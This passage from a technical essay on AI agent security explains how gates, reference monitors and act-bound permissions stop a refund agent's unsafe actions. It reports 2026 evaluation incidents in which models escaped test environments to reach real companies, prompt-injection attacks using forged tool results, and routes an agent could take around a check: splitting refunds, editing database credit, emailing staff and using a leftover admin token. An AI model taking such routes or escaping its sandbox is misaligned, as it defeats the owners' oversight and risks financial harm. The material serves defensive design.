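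A system can also have a route that no one has listed, as several AI companies found in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached the real systems of one of three outside organisations. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, knew that the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a further incident, from January, that Anthropic did not discover until August.

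Other companies made similar disclosures. Meta made its disclosure on 5 August and also blamed a misconfiguration at Irregular, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had reached three real companies during a test in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). OpenAI also reported an incident in Irregular's environments.

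Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosed incidents to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, so the failures at the four companies were not independent. Anthropic's three incidents, however, arose in three different scenarios. Irregular puts the frequency below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but The Record notes that Irregular has not given a total count. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had not thought its incidents called for disclosure, so the public record may be incomplete.

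The models in these tests were told to break into a target and ran without the usual safeguards, so their incident rates do not carry over to a refund agent. But it is still hard to discover an open route by watching an agent work. At Anthropic's rate of 6 runs in 141,006, a sample of 10,000 runs would have about a 65% chance of containing no incident. Trying to open a connection from inside the test machine would have exposed the route at once. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

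### Can permitted actions add up to a forbidden result?

Suppose the shop's check refuses any single refund above $50. An agent that may not refund $400 on an order can then send eight refunds of $50. The check tests whether

aᵢ ≤ 50 for each refund aᵢ,

but the shop wanted

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ 50 for each order.

A check can test the second condition only if it has a record of earlier refunds. That record has to include every refund made through the effector, whichever agent requested it. If two agents each refund $50 on the same order, the total breaks the rule, even though neither agent's own history shows a violation.

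A forbidden result can also come from combining different kinds of permitted calls. The refund agent is allowed to read a customer's address and send emails, but it must not email one customer's address to another. To look for such cases, the shop can list the results it wants to rule out and search for the shortest series of permitted calls that produces each one.

The case for asking this question rests on examples like these rather than measured rates. Wu and colleagues note that some existing monitors do restrict histories of actions. Lilienthal and Hong's simple monitor tracks the order of tool calls and halts when a risky pair is about to complete. They attribute its poor detection to judging pairs from the tools' descriptions alone, without the user's request or the agent's plan. In the shop example, a rule against sending any email after reading an address would block ordinary replies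 about deliveries. The rule has to take into account whose address it was and who will receive the email.

### After a timeout, does anyone know whether the effect happened?

Suppose the shop's server sends a refund instruction and receives no reply for 30 seconds. The instruction may never have arrived, the provider may have paid but its reply was lost, or the instruction may still be in a queue. The server can't tell which of these happened. If it sends the refund again, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, the customer may get nothing. If the shop made 3,000 refunds of $40 in a month, 1% timed out, and the provider had already paid half of those, retrying them all would pay 15 customers twice and cost $600.

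An agent can make this worse because the software around it often passes a timeout to the model as an error message, which the model may take to mean that the refund failed. It may then try another tool or reword the request, so the provider can't recognise the duplicate. Jiang and colleagues warn of a related problem with one-time login codes. If a code expires before the agent uses it, the agent may retry indefinitely or lock the account.

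Stopping the agent does not cancel a refund instruction that the server has already sent. The shop can ask the payment provider whether the refund went through, but "no refund found" is conclusive only if the provider can no longer carry out the instruction. A developer can test for this weakness by cutting the connection to a test account just after the server sends an instruction. The server should record the outcome as unknown until the provider confirms it, because if it records a failure, the shop could pay the refund twice.

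### Four routes out of the refund agent

Suppose the shop has put its refund check and payment key in an enclave, as described earlier. Besides the refund tool, the agent has a database login for looking up orders and can access the support mailbox. A search of the server finds an administrator token for the payment provider that a developer saved in a settings file a year ago.

| Route | What the agent could do with it | Does the refund check apply? |
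|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | Refund a card payment | Yes |
| Database login | Read or change customer records, orders and store credit | No |
| Support mailbox | Disclose customer data, or ask staff to make a refund | No |
| Administrator token | Anything the shop's provider account allows | No |

When a refund goes through the refund tool, the check covers the exact action if the program in the enclave chooses the card payment and currency itself. The program must also reread the order's status just before paying, keep running totals, and handle timeouts.

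The database login is more dangerous than it looks. Store credit is a number in the database, so an agent that can write there could give a customer $400 to spend without involving the payment provider. It could also falsely mark order 1128 as damaged, and the refund check would then approve a refund even though the check was working as designed. A read-only login would prevent both, although the agent could still read customer data and disclose it by email.

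The agent could use the support mailbox to email the finance team that a customer is owed $400. An employee who trusts messages from support might then issue the refund on the staff's admin page, acting as a human version of Hardy's confused deputy. If the shop registered its provider account under the support address, password-reset emails for that account also arrive in this mailbox.

The enclave offers no protection while the administrator token is valid, because the provider accepts the token for the same payments. The shop should cancel the token first, which takes minutes. Improving the refund check instead would strengthen only one of the four routes.

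### The five usual safeguards against the five questions

The table rates each safeguard in its usual form. Where a stricter setup changes the answer, the change appears after the semicolon. "Fully" means the safeguard settles only that one question if it works as designed, so it can still approve a refund that nobody owes.

| Safeguard | 1. Exact action | 2. Still true | 3. Other routes | 4. Sequences | 5. Completion |
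|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output moderation | Partly | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all; partly if it receives earlier calls | Not at all |
| Access control | Partly; fully with rules on exact arguments | Partly; fully if the effector checks and acts in one step | Partly | Not at all; partly with running totals | Not at all |
| Trusted execution | Partly | Not at all; partly if the enclave also sends the action | Not at all; fully if it holds the only credential the effector accepts | Not at all | Not at all |
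| Simulation | Partly; fully for local changes kept from the trial | Not at all; fully for local changes kept from the trial | Not at all | Not at all; partly if the trial covers the whole sequence | Not at all |
| Audit | Not at all | Not at all | Partly, afterwards | Partly, afterwards | Partly; fully if the effector's own records are final |

No row answers every question, so Das is right that each of these safeguards, taken alone, leaves the final step under-protected. But Das overstates the case against access control by describing only its coarsest form, which decides who or what may request an operation. Wu and colleagues concede that some authorization systems can evaluate "highly specific requests, including exact operation parameters", and name Cedar and Open Policy Agent, in which developers write such rules. With either, a company could permit a refund only if its amount, order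 and card payment match an approved request.

Das objects that other software may ignore the decisions of this kind of policy engine. The shop's server can do so if it holds the payment key and merely consults the engine. But if the payment provider applies the rule itself, no payment can happen without that check. A company can therefore remove this weakness by changing where it installs the engine.

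His own remedy also leaves two of the questions open. It ties a one-time permission to a single act, but eight $50 refunds could each receive a valid permission unless something tracks the total. After a timeout, a permission marked as used does not show whether the customer received the money.

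## Building a gate that every effect must pass

If the payment provider will not apply the shop's refund rules, the shop has to apply them itself. It needs a gate, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action at the execution boundary. The gate protects the shop only if every path to an effect passes through it, a property called complete mediation.

### The reference monitor

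James Anderson set out this design in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. His reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource, and it has to meet three conditions:

- The system invokes it on every attempt.
- The programs it checks cannot tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify thoroughly.

The shop's forgotten administrator token breaks complete mediation, because payments made with it bypass the gate. If the refund limit is in a settings file that the agent can edit, the agent can tamper with the gate.

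Developers more easily neglect to keep the gate small. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes OpenParallax, a personal agent that runs the model in one process and checks and executes its actions in another, called the engine. The model's process cannot open files, run tools or change the checks. Each time this process starts, it attempts several forbidden actions, such as writing a file and opening a network connection, and the program refuses to run if any of them succeeds. This test is an easy way to catch a misconfigured barrier. But the engine also contains browser automation, a memory system and a web server. That is far more code than a team can verify thoroughly, and a flaw in any of these components could expose the checks.

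### From a proposal to one exact action

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) adapts the reference monitor to language models. It treats the model as untrusted and divides each action into three phases. In the propose phase, the model picks an action from a finite list and fills in its arguments. In the decide phase, ordinary code with no language model checks the proposal against a policy. In the execute phase, trusted software called an adapter turns the approved action into a real instruction to the effector, so the model never writes that instruction itself.

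The refund agent might need only four actions: look up an order, reply to the customer, refund an order, and pass the case to staff. Each action has typed arguments. A refund takes the number of an existing order and a positive amount in whole cents, so the gate rejects −40 or "about forty dollars" before it applies any rule. The action has no field for the card or the currency, because the gate looks up both in the order record before it decides.

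A list of permitted actions blocks any action the developers forgot, while a list of forbidden actions allows it, as with the fragile denylists in Rashidi's survey.

The same action can also arrive in different forms. One model may write the amount as `40` and another as `"40.00"`, and the fields may come in either order. The gate therefore converts every proposal to a single canonical form before checking it. Fatmi (2026) demonstrates this in *Faramesh* with three versions of an email. One has its fields in a different order, and another has an empty extra field and a stray space after the text. His gate, also called Faramesh, converts all three to the same bytes, so they have the same hash.

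A canonical form has to keep every difference that the effector acts on. Dropping a trailing space is harmless in most emails, but dropping one from a file name could point to a different file. The adapter also has to build its instruction from the canonical form. If a model outputs a refund with two `amount` fields, 40 and then 400, some software keeps the first value and some keeps the last. A gate that approved $40 and then forwarded the original text could therefore cause a payment of $400.

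### Three rules and three calls

The gate's decision is a function of the action type *a*, the arguments *x* and the context *c*:

decide(a, x, c) ∈ {allow, deny}

The function is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same answer. The context holds the facts that the rules need, such as the customer's identity and the earlier refunds on an order. The gate must take these facts from the shop's own systems, not from the model.

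Suppose the shop writes three rules for refunds:

1. The order belongs to the customer who is signed in to the chat.
2. All refunds on the order, including the proposed one, total at most $50.
3. The order has a damage report from the courier or from a member of staff.

The customer who bought order 1182 is signed in, and the agent proposes three calls.

| Proposed call | Customer's own order? | Total at most $50? | Damage report? | Decision |
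|---|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=40.00)` | Yes | Yes, $40 | Yes, from the courier | Allow |
| `issue_refund(order=1128, amount=40.00)` | No | Yes, $40 | No | Deny |
| `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=40.00)`, ten minutes later | Yes | No, $80 | Yes, from the courier | Deny |

The model swapped two digits in the call on order 1128. The repeated call might come from a timeout or from a customer who claims the money never arrived, and the gate refuses it in either case. To enforce the total, the gate must count each refund as soon as it allows it, because two calls arriving together could both pass if the gate waited for the provider's confirmation.

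The gate will also refuse a valid claim for $60, so the agent must be able to pass such cases to staff.

Bhattarai and Vu prove a theorem about what this kind of gate guarantees. If the decision function is deterministic, contains no language model and mediates every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is outside the list or that the function denies. The proof is short because the assumptions contain nearly all of the conclusion. The assumptions are still useful as a checklist for a real system, and complete mediation is the hardest item on it.

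### Keeping the credential in the adapter

The most reliable way to get complete mediation is to give the payment key only to the adapter. This can be done with the enclave described earlier or with a credential broker, a service that stores credentials and uses them on a program's behalf so that the program never holds them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) combines a broker with a gate on a different machine from the agent, which leaves no secrets on the agent's machine for an attacker to steal.

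*aiAuthZ* also authenticates the sender of each incoming message. In its tests, this stopped impersonation that rules about the action alone had missed. The shop's ownership rule needs the same protection, because it fails if a customer can sign in as somebody else or if the gate accepts a name typed into the chat as proof of identity.

Many products put the check somewhere more convenient. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a specification for gates. The passport is a signed list of what an agent may do, with limits such as a maximum payment. The check runs in a hook, which is code that the agent's software runs before each tool call. Developers can add a hook to Claude Code, Cursor or LangChain without changing the tools themselves.

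A hook works only if the agent's software calls it every time, which Uchibeke lists as an assumption that his algorithm cannot prove. A hook also checks only the call it receives. If the payment key is on the agent's machine and the agent can run shell commands, the hook may approve a harmless-looking script that sends a payment. A shop can use hooks as an additional check but should still keep the key out of the agent's reach.

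In Faramesh, the component that executes actions accepts only those that carry a permission from the gate. Fatmi, whose company develops the system, tested it on one computer. He tried to bypass the gate by calling the tool directly, reaching it through different client software, and reusing an old permission for a new action. Each method failed in all 10,000 attempts. When he made the gate time out or switched it off, the system blocked the action in all 200 trials.

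Fatmi also reports a coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which is harder to reconcile with these results. He defines coverage as the share of execution attempts that did not lead to an action without valid permission, so the figure, taken literally, means that about 7 in 10,000 attempts did lead to one. He attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose, but complete mediation requires a coverage of exactly 1 even under those conditions.

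### What a gate can enforce

Some rules are beyond any gate, however well the shop builds it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a program can break only at some definite point, after which nothing can repair the violation. Let *P* be the set of permitted histories, and let *h*[..i] be the first *i* steps of a history *h*. Then *P* is a safety property if

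h ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that h[..i] followed by t is ∉ P, for every continuation t.

The $50 limit is a safety property: once the shop has paid $80 on an order, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The gate can prevent it by refusing the payment that would exceed the limit.

Some safety properties depend on earlier actions as well as the current one. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce it with two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows messages, and moves to "file read" after the first read, where it refuses them all. In the shop, the gate similarly keeps a running total for each order. A gate without memory cannot enforce either rule. The first version of the Open Agent Passport checks each call separately, and Uchibeke acknowledges that someone could get a large transfer through by splitting it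 into small ones. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

A gate that refuses actions also can't make required actions happen. "Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property, because however long a customer has waited, the refund could still come. Adding a five-day deadline makes it one, because a missed refund becomes a permanent violation when the fifth day ends. But Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, showed that a monitor still cannot enforce it, because the rule is broken by the passing of time, which a monitor can observe but not prevent. The gate can enforce "no second refund within 24 hours of the first", because it can block the refund that would break the rule.

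This is also why "the customer is treated fairly" cannot be one of the shop's rules. No single reply makes unfair treatment final, since the shop may correct it later. Fairness also depends on how the shop treats other customers in the same position, which this customer's history doesn't show. The shop can enforce only a substitute, such as a rule that the agent cannot close a complaint until a refund or a staff decision is on record. The agent could obey that rule and still treat customers unfairly.

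Any stricter substitute that implies the desired rule will enforce it, but will also forbid some harmless histories. Schneider points to the extreme case, a rule that forbids everything. Under such a rule, a gate would prevent payments to the wrong person by refusing all payments.

### Tracking where an argument came from

A monitor also cannot enforce secrecy exactly. Whether a secret influenced an email depends on what the email would have contained if the secret had been different, but the monitor has only the email that the agent wrote. The ban on sending anything after reading a file is a crude substitute. A gate can be more selective if trusted software records where each piece of information came from.

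The model can't reliably keep this record. Bhattarai and Vu argue that any way it learns to tell instructions from documents must depend on their content, which an attacker can imitate. Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Developers fixed it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database no longer treated the data as commands.

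In Bhattarai and Vu's design, trusted code labels each item when it enters the system. The labels run from untrusted through internal to confidential, and information may move only to places with the same label or a higher one. In their example, a PDF contains hidden instructions to email a private key to the attacker. The model may well propose that email, but the gate blocks it because the key came from a confidential file and nobody has released it through a separate, logged step.

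These labels prevent leaks, but an attacker could still use text to influence whom the agent pays, because untrusted information can move upwards. The shop would also need rules about where information comes from. For instance, the gate could require the address for a receipt to come from the customer's account, and refuse one taken from the text of an email.

The model's output is hard to label because the model mixes everything it reads. After it has read an attacker's email, any word it writes could reflect that email. If all its later output inherits the untrusted label, the gate will block much ordinary work, but if it doesn't, the attacker's influence goes unrecorded. Bhattarai and Vu address this by splitting the agent. A part without privileges reads the documents, and the part that acts receives only labelled summaries or extracted fields. In the shop, the first part could be limited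 to passing on an order number, so the sentence "you must pay me $400" would never reach the part that makes refunds. An attacker could still supply someone else's order number, but the ownership rule would catch that.

An open question for this design is how much useful work such labelling prevents. Bhattarai and Vu set targets of blocking fewer than 5% of harmless actions and losing less than 10% of completed tasks, but they report no measurements. OpenParallax labels files by their location and by patterns in their content, and Fokou notes that a secret that matches no pattern gets no label.

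### Evidence from attacks on payment agents

The best-known test result for a gate comes from the Open Agent Passport. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops it, ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into transferring money. At the easiest level, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest, none of 879 did, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

This comparison provides little evidence of how well the gate separates good payments from bad ones. The easiest level allowed payments to any recipient, so the gate had almost nothing to refuse. At the hardest level, the agent had no permission to make payments, which is Schneider's extreme case. Participants also chose which level to attempt.

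Uchibeke (2026) supplied the missing evidence in a September follow-up, *APort Vault*, by replaying 4,371 of the contest's attacks on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without the gate. At the three middle levels, the policy allowed payments only to one or three named recipients.

| Middle levels | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
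| Runs with a payment to a prohibited recipient | 140 | 0 |
| Same model, attack and replay method (68,970 pairs) | 105 | 0 |

With the gate in place, 25,370 runs still included a successful payment, so the gate did not achieve this by blocking everything. Of the 187 transfer calls it refused at these levels, 148 named a prohibited recipient.

Of the 140 attacks that succeeded without the gate, 103 used a forged tool result in the attacker's own message, stating that the recipient had passed verification. These attacks worked on seven of the models. The gate helped because it compares the actual recipient with the list and never reads the conversation, so a forged result has no effect on it.

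Without the gate, the models paid a prohibited recipient in only about 0.2% of runs, and five of the 14 models never did. The 140 failures came from only 24 of the contest's 790 sessions at these levels, with 67 from a single session, so the rate without the gate could be very different with other attackers. The zero rate with the gate depends less on who attacks, because persuasion does not affect a list of recipients. But most of the attacks tried to persuade the model, and few looked for bugs in the gate or a way around it.

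Every payment in this test followed an attacker's message, including the 25,370 that the gate allowed. The allowed payments went to permitted recipients, but nobody established whether they should have happened. Because the test included no ordinary customers, it can't show how often the gate would refuse a legitimate payment.

### When the rules are wrong or incomplete

A gate enforces its rules even if they are bad. The passport's ready-made refund policy, as Uchibeke prints it, checks the amount, currency and reason for the refund but does not require the order number, so it would allow the $40 refund on order 1128. Installing that policy would not be enough to make refunds safe. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in his survey depends on the policy author being honest and does not address mistakes in writing the policy.

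Fokou's tests found several such gaps in his first set of rules, which left out credential files, the system's list of user accounts and some of the agent's own files. He sent harmful tool calls straight to the checks, without a model, and then added rules and 17 patterns to close the gaps.

Bhattarai and Vu reply to this objection that a gate only has to enforce what people have specified, not decide whether an action is safe in general, which may be impossible. They recommend starting with conservative rules and extending them as testing exposes gaps. This is a fair answer, although people still have the hard job of deciding what the rules should be. But rules are easier to correct than a model, because someone can read three of them in a minute, find the faulty one and replace it without retraining anything. The shop can reduce mistakes by testing new rules on last year's refunds before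 enforcing them, and by requiring a second employee to approve each change.

### Actions that resist typing

A gate works well for refunds because two arguments describe a refund completely. Shell commands and screen clicks are harder to check, since a shell command can do almost anything and a click is only a pair of coordinates. OpenParallax checks the command `python script.py` but not the contents of the script, so an agent could write a harmful program and then run it. Bhattarai and Vu accept that their finite list cannot include unlimited free-form execution, and they regard this restriction as an advantage. But it would make a coding agent much less useful.

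A better solution is to let the agent work freely in an isolated area with no credentials and no open network, and put the gate where effects leave that area. A coding agent can then run any script it likes on its own copy of the code, while publishing the result is a typed action with rules. ceLLMate applies this idea to browser agents. It checks requests to websites instead of clicks because, as Rashidi explains, any change to a website's records must reach the site through a request. According to Uchibeke's summary, ceLLMate blocked all 12 simulated prompt injections in its tests and made the agent 7% to 15% slower. Twelve attacks are too few to say much about its failure rate, but the example shows that a gate can check even an agent's clicks through the requests they produce.

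### When strictness blocks useful work

Fokou measured the trade-off between safety and blocked work in OpenParallax, which combines fixed rules, hand-written patterns, a trained classifier and a second language model.

| Setting | Attacks blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

In the strictest setting, the classifier examines every action. In the default setting, it leaves seven types, including writing files and sending emails, to the language model. The strictest setting therefore blocked the last three attacks but also refused more than a third of ordinary actions, and a user would soon turn such a system off. The default's score of 0 in 50 is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Fokou also closed the gaps in his rules before reporting the final results, so the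 figures do not show how the system would handle new attacks.

The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false alarms, and the language model caused the other four. The fixed rules and hand-written patterns caused none. The classifier mistook ordinary file contents and emails for prompt injections because its training data consisted of prompt injections. But the fixed rules stopped only 43 of the 280 attacks. Stopping the rest required the patterns, the classifier, the language model or, in one case, a person. Fixed rules cause few false alarms when they cover only clear cases, but a general-purpose agent often takes actions that are not clear cases.

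The shop's gate can rely much more heavily on fixed rules because its agent has only a few actions. It can also use a classifier to refuse a refund, but never to allow one that the rules forbid. When a rule blocks a legitimate request, such as the $60 claim, the gate can pass it to an employee. Faramesh has a third decision, "defer", for this purpose. The passport's specification includes one too, although Uchibeke had not implemented it by March. Speed is rarely a problem, since Fatmi measured a median of 2.2 milliseconds per decision and Uchibeke a median of 53, far less than the model takes to choose an action.

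## Tying each permission to one exact act

A gate protects the shop only if the refund it allowed is the refund that goes out. If the gate checks the refund and sends the payment in a single step, the two are unlikely to differ. But these steps are often separate, for instance because one team runs the rules and another runs the payment software. If the payment software receives only the word "approved", it can't check whether the approval was for $40 or $400.

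An act-bound permission solves this problem. It is valid for one exact action with fixed arguments, once, for a limited time.

### A permission that fits only one refund

Suppose the gate allows the $40 refund on order 1182. It first collects every value that determines the payment into one record:

a = (refund, order 1182, 4000 cents, USD, card payment 7731, nonce, expires 12:05)

The card payment identifies the payee, because the money goes back to the card that made it, and the nonce makes each record unique. The gate then computes a hash of the record and signs it with a private key:

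h = Hash(a)

permission = (nonce, expiry, Sign(h))

The signature is necessary because anyone can compute a hash, but only the gate can sign one. The record also needs clear boundaries between its fields. If the gate joined the order number and the amount without a separator, order 1182 with 4000 cents and order 118 with 24000 cents would both become 11824000. A permission to refund $40 on the first order would also be valid for a $240 refund on the second.

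The effector receives the permission together with the payment instruction. Before paying, it takes four steps:

1. It recomputes the hash from the instruction it is about to carry out.
2. It checks that the gate signed that hash.
3. It checks that the permission has not expired.
4. It checks that nobody has used the nonce before, and marks it as used in the same indivisible step.

If faulty or hostile software changes 4000 cents to 40000 in transit, the recomputed hash no longer matches the signed one, and the effector rejects the payment. If someone resends the unchanged instruction, the effector rejects it because the nonce is already marked. The agent could request a new permission, but the gate would deny the request based on its running total for the order.

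The effector has to compute the hash from the values it will actually use. If it hashed a copy of the record and then took the amount from somewhere else, every check would pass and the shop could still pay $400.

Someone who steals such a permission can at most send the approved $40 to the right customer slightly early. The token at PocketOS, by contrast, worked for every operation on the account.

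These checks still miss a refund that a colleague makes by phone at 12:03. To catch it, the gate can add the version number of the order's record to *a*. The effector then compares that number with the current one and refuses if anything about the order has changed.

If a payment provider accepts any instruction with a valid key, the shop has to make these checks itself in the adapter, the program that holds the payment key. The permission protects the refund only as far as the adapter. After that, the shop relies on an encrypted connection and on the provider to pay what the instruction states.

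### Retrying safely after a timeout

Allowing each permission to be used only once causes a problem when the provider's reply never arrives. If the adapter marks the permission as used before sending the instruction, it can't retry with that permission, even though the customer may have received nothing. If it waits for the reply before marking the permission, a crash just after the payment leaves the permission usable even though the refund has already gone out.

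An idempotency key resolves this. It is an identifier that stays the same for every attempt at one operation. The gate assigns a key, say `refund-5093`, when it first allows the refund, and includes it in the hashed record. The adapter marks the permission as pending and sends the instruction with the key. If no reply comes, it sends the same instruction with the same key. The provider keeps each key together with its result, so the retry is safe in each of the three possible situations:

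- If the first instruction never arrived, the provider pays now.
- If the provider paid and its reply was lost, it returns the stored reply without paying again.
- If the first instruction is still in a queue, the provider recognises the duplicate and carries out only one of them.

To ensure that the customer gets the $40 only once, the provider must support idempotency keys, reject a key reused with a different amount, and keep keys long enough to catch late retries. If it deletes them after a day, a retry on the third day pays the customer again.

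Software rather than the model has to manage the key, because if the model proposed the refund again after a timeout, a new key would make it count as a new refund. If the permission expires while the outcome is still unknown, the adapter should ask the gate for a new permission with the old key, and the gate should count it as the same refund. The retry then has to satisfy the current rules but can't pay the refund twice.

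Some effectors, such as many mail servers, offer no such key, so after a timeout the shop can either risk sending a message twice or leave the case to an employee.

### Dynamic linking in European payment law

Banks faced a version of this problem before AI agents existed. A customer confirms an online payment with a code, and a criminal changes the payee before the payment reaches the bank. A 2018 EU regulation, in its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the code to be specific to the amount and payee the customer agreed to, and to become invalid if either changes. This is called dynamic linking. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the underlying duty applies to electronic payments made remotely.

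The law does not require a particular technology. Its recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mention one-time passwords and digital signatures, and allow other cryptographic methods that meet the same requirements.

Dynamic linking does not help a customer whom a criminal has talked into paying the wrong person. The customer agreed to that payee and amount, so the code is valid. An act-bound permission likewise does not protect against a customer who lies about broken goods.

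If a customer approves several payments together, the rule requires the code to be specific to the total and the payees, but not to the amount each payee receives. The rule would therefore allow the same code for a batch that pays two people $40 each and one that pays them $10 and $70. A hash of the full list of payments would differ between the two.

The regulation protects people who make payments, so it probably does not cover a shop's refund agent. The European Commission proposed a new payment services regulation in 2023, so a company that relies on the 2018 text should check that it still applies.

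### Building blocks for act-bound permissions

Developers can build part of this on OAuth, a standard that many services already use to let one program obtain limited access to another on someone's behalf. An ordinary OAuth token carries a scope such as "may issue refunds". Rich authorization requests, an extension that the IETF published in 2023, let a program ask for something much narrower, such as a payment of $40 to one named account. The extension defines how to state these details, but each service still has to define which details it supports and enforce them. The resulting token is also not automatically limited to a single use.

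Another extension protects against token theft. An ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, but a sender-bound token works only for a program that proves it has a particular private key. In the version called DPoP, also from 2023, the program signs a short proof for each request that covers the type of request, the web address it goes to and the token. The proof does not cover the body of the request, which usually contains the amount, so software that holds the key could still change $40 to $400.

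Transaction tokens are meant for requests that pass through several services inside one company. When the refund request enters the shop's systems, a token service issues a short-lived signed token containing the transaction details. Each later service can compare its own instruction with those details and detect, for example, that order 1182 has become 1128. The design relies on short lifetimes and does not by itself prevent a second use. The IETF's OAuth group was still drafting it in 2025.

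Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, authorizes purchases through mandates, which are statements the user signs cryptographically. In the announced version, a user who is present signs a cart mandate for exact items at an exact price. A user who will be away instead signs an intent mandate, which sets limits such as "two concert tickets for at most $200" and lets the agent choose within them. Only the cart mandate is an act-bound permission. An intent mandate works more like a rule at a gate, and a deceptive seller could still steer the agent to a bad purchase within the limits.

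AP2 and transaction tokens were both still changing in 2025, so developers should check the current specifications before using them. None of these mechanisms secures the whole refund on its own. The shop would need a permission that states the refund's exact details, works only once and is checked at the effector itself.

### How EBL-Core decides

EBL-Core, the specification by Wu and colleagues, sets out how such pieces should fit together. It defines what a system must check and record before one exact action may go ahead. The decision is a function:

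Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)

Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a company that moves money in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The intent: a structured version of the request | Up to 10,000 USDC from one account to Alice |
| x | The exact candidate action | 7,500 USDC to Alice, with a fee of at most 25 |
| K | The root policy, which other rules cannot weaken | At most 10,000; Alice is on the approved list; the balance is sufficient |
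| P | The operational policy for daily use | At most 9,000; enough people have approved |
| Ev | The evidence | The approved list, a balance record and the approvals |
| Ctx, t | The relevant state and the time | The account is enabled and holds 10,000; ledger version 42 |
| d, r, π | The decision, the reason and a checkable derivation | Allow |

The function allows the action only if the action fits the intent, both policies permit it, and every required piece of evidence is valid. It refuses if any of that evidence is missing, expired, contradictory or of unknown status. The operational policy can add requirements but can't remove the root policy's.

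Like the gate's decision function, this function must be deterministic. It may not use a clock, network service or language model that is not among its declared inputs. A classifier's output could still serve as evidence if the system records it before the decision.

### From decision to payment in EBL-Core

EBL-Core turns a positive decision on a transfer into an execution release contract, a record that ties the decision to hashes of all its inputs and to a period of validity. A separate component verifies the contract and issues a grant for that one transfer. Using the grant is called redemption. Only the grant authorizes the transfer, so the company can give an auditor the contract without giving them the power to move money.

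A grant starts as "issued" and can then become "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", but it can never go back. If someone changes the recipient from Alice to Bob, the hash no longer matches and redemption fails. If a manager revokes the grant just as the agent tries to use it, whichever step takes effect first decides the outcome.

At redemption, the system checks the conditions again. The versions of both policies, the evidence and the recorded context must all be identical to those at the decision. This check would catch the colleague's refund by phone, provided the context includes the state of the order. It can also block harmless payments. In the transfer example, the context contains the version of the whole ledger, so an unrelated deposit could make the grant unusable. On a busy account this might happen constantly. A developer should therefore include in the context only the facts that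 the decision depends on.

The system must also perform the final check, the use of the grant and the effect as one indivisible step, or refuse to act. A database can do this for its own records, but the shop's server can't do it for a payment, because the grant is in the shop's database and the money is at an outside provider. The shop could treat sending the instruction as the effect and use an idempotency key to keep the provider from carrying it out twice, but the guarantee would then cover only the sending, not the payment itself.

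### What the EBL-Core tests establish

Wu and colleagues wrote a small program for the transfer example and tested it in several ways:

- In 34 fixed cases, which included malformed requests, policy violations and bad evidence, the program gave the expected decision and reason every time.
- All 15 checks of the contract and the grant came out as specified. They included altered contracts, expired grants and second uses.
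- In 100 trials, 32 requests tried to redeem the same grant at once. Exactly one succeeded in each trial, and it produced exactly one effect.
- In 100 races between revoking a grant and redeeming it, no effect ever followed a revocation.

The simultaneous attempts are the most useful of these tests, because a program that checks the grant first and marks it as used only afterwards could easily pay twice. A second program independently recomputed each decision. During development, this showed that the two programs classified an empty recipient field differently, and the team fixed the discrepancy.

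The evidence is still limited. The tests used a data store in one computer's memory, and the effect was a test entry, not a payment. The second program shares some code with the first, so both could miss a mistake in the shared part. The team also chose the test cases. None of the six existing mechanisms it compared with EBL-Core natively has all of EBL-Core's properties, but this is unsurprising because the list of properties was drawn from EBL-Core.

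Wu and colleagues leave some gaps for the deployed system to close, such as other routes to the effector. They also acknowledge that the specification does not establish that the intent object matches what the person wanted. If an earlier step misread the request and entered Bob instead of Alice, EBL-Core would protect the payment to Bob from any later change. The specification also does not establish that the root policy is right, or that a redeemed grant led to the intended result.

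### The Das architecture

*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) similarly separates decision from effect, but gives the effector a larger role. A proposed action, which the paper calls a "candidate act", has no effect at first. A protected validator, such as a program in a TEE, checks the act against the rules, records evidence of the check and issues a permission tied to the act's hash. Even after the validator approves the act, the effector must verify the permission itself immediately before acting.

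The permission works at only one effector, so an agent can't use a permission for the refund tool in a shell. It is also sender-bound, meaning that only the sender it was issued to can use it. It carries the current values of several counters, including one for the policy and one for revocations. When the company changes a rule, it advances the policy counter, and effectors refuse every permission with the old value. This cancels all outstanding permissions at once, without anyone having to find them.

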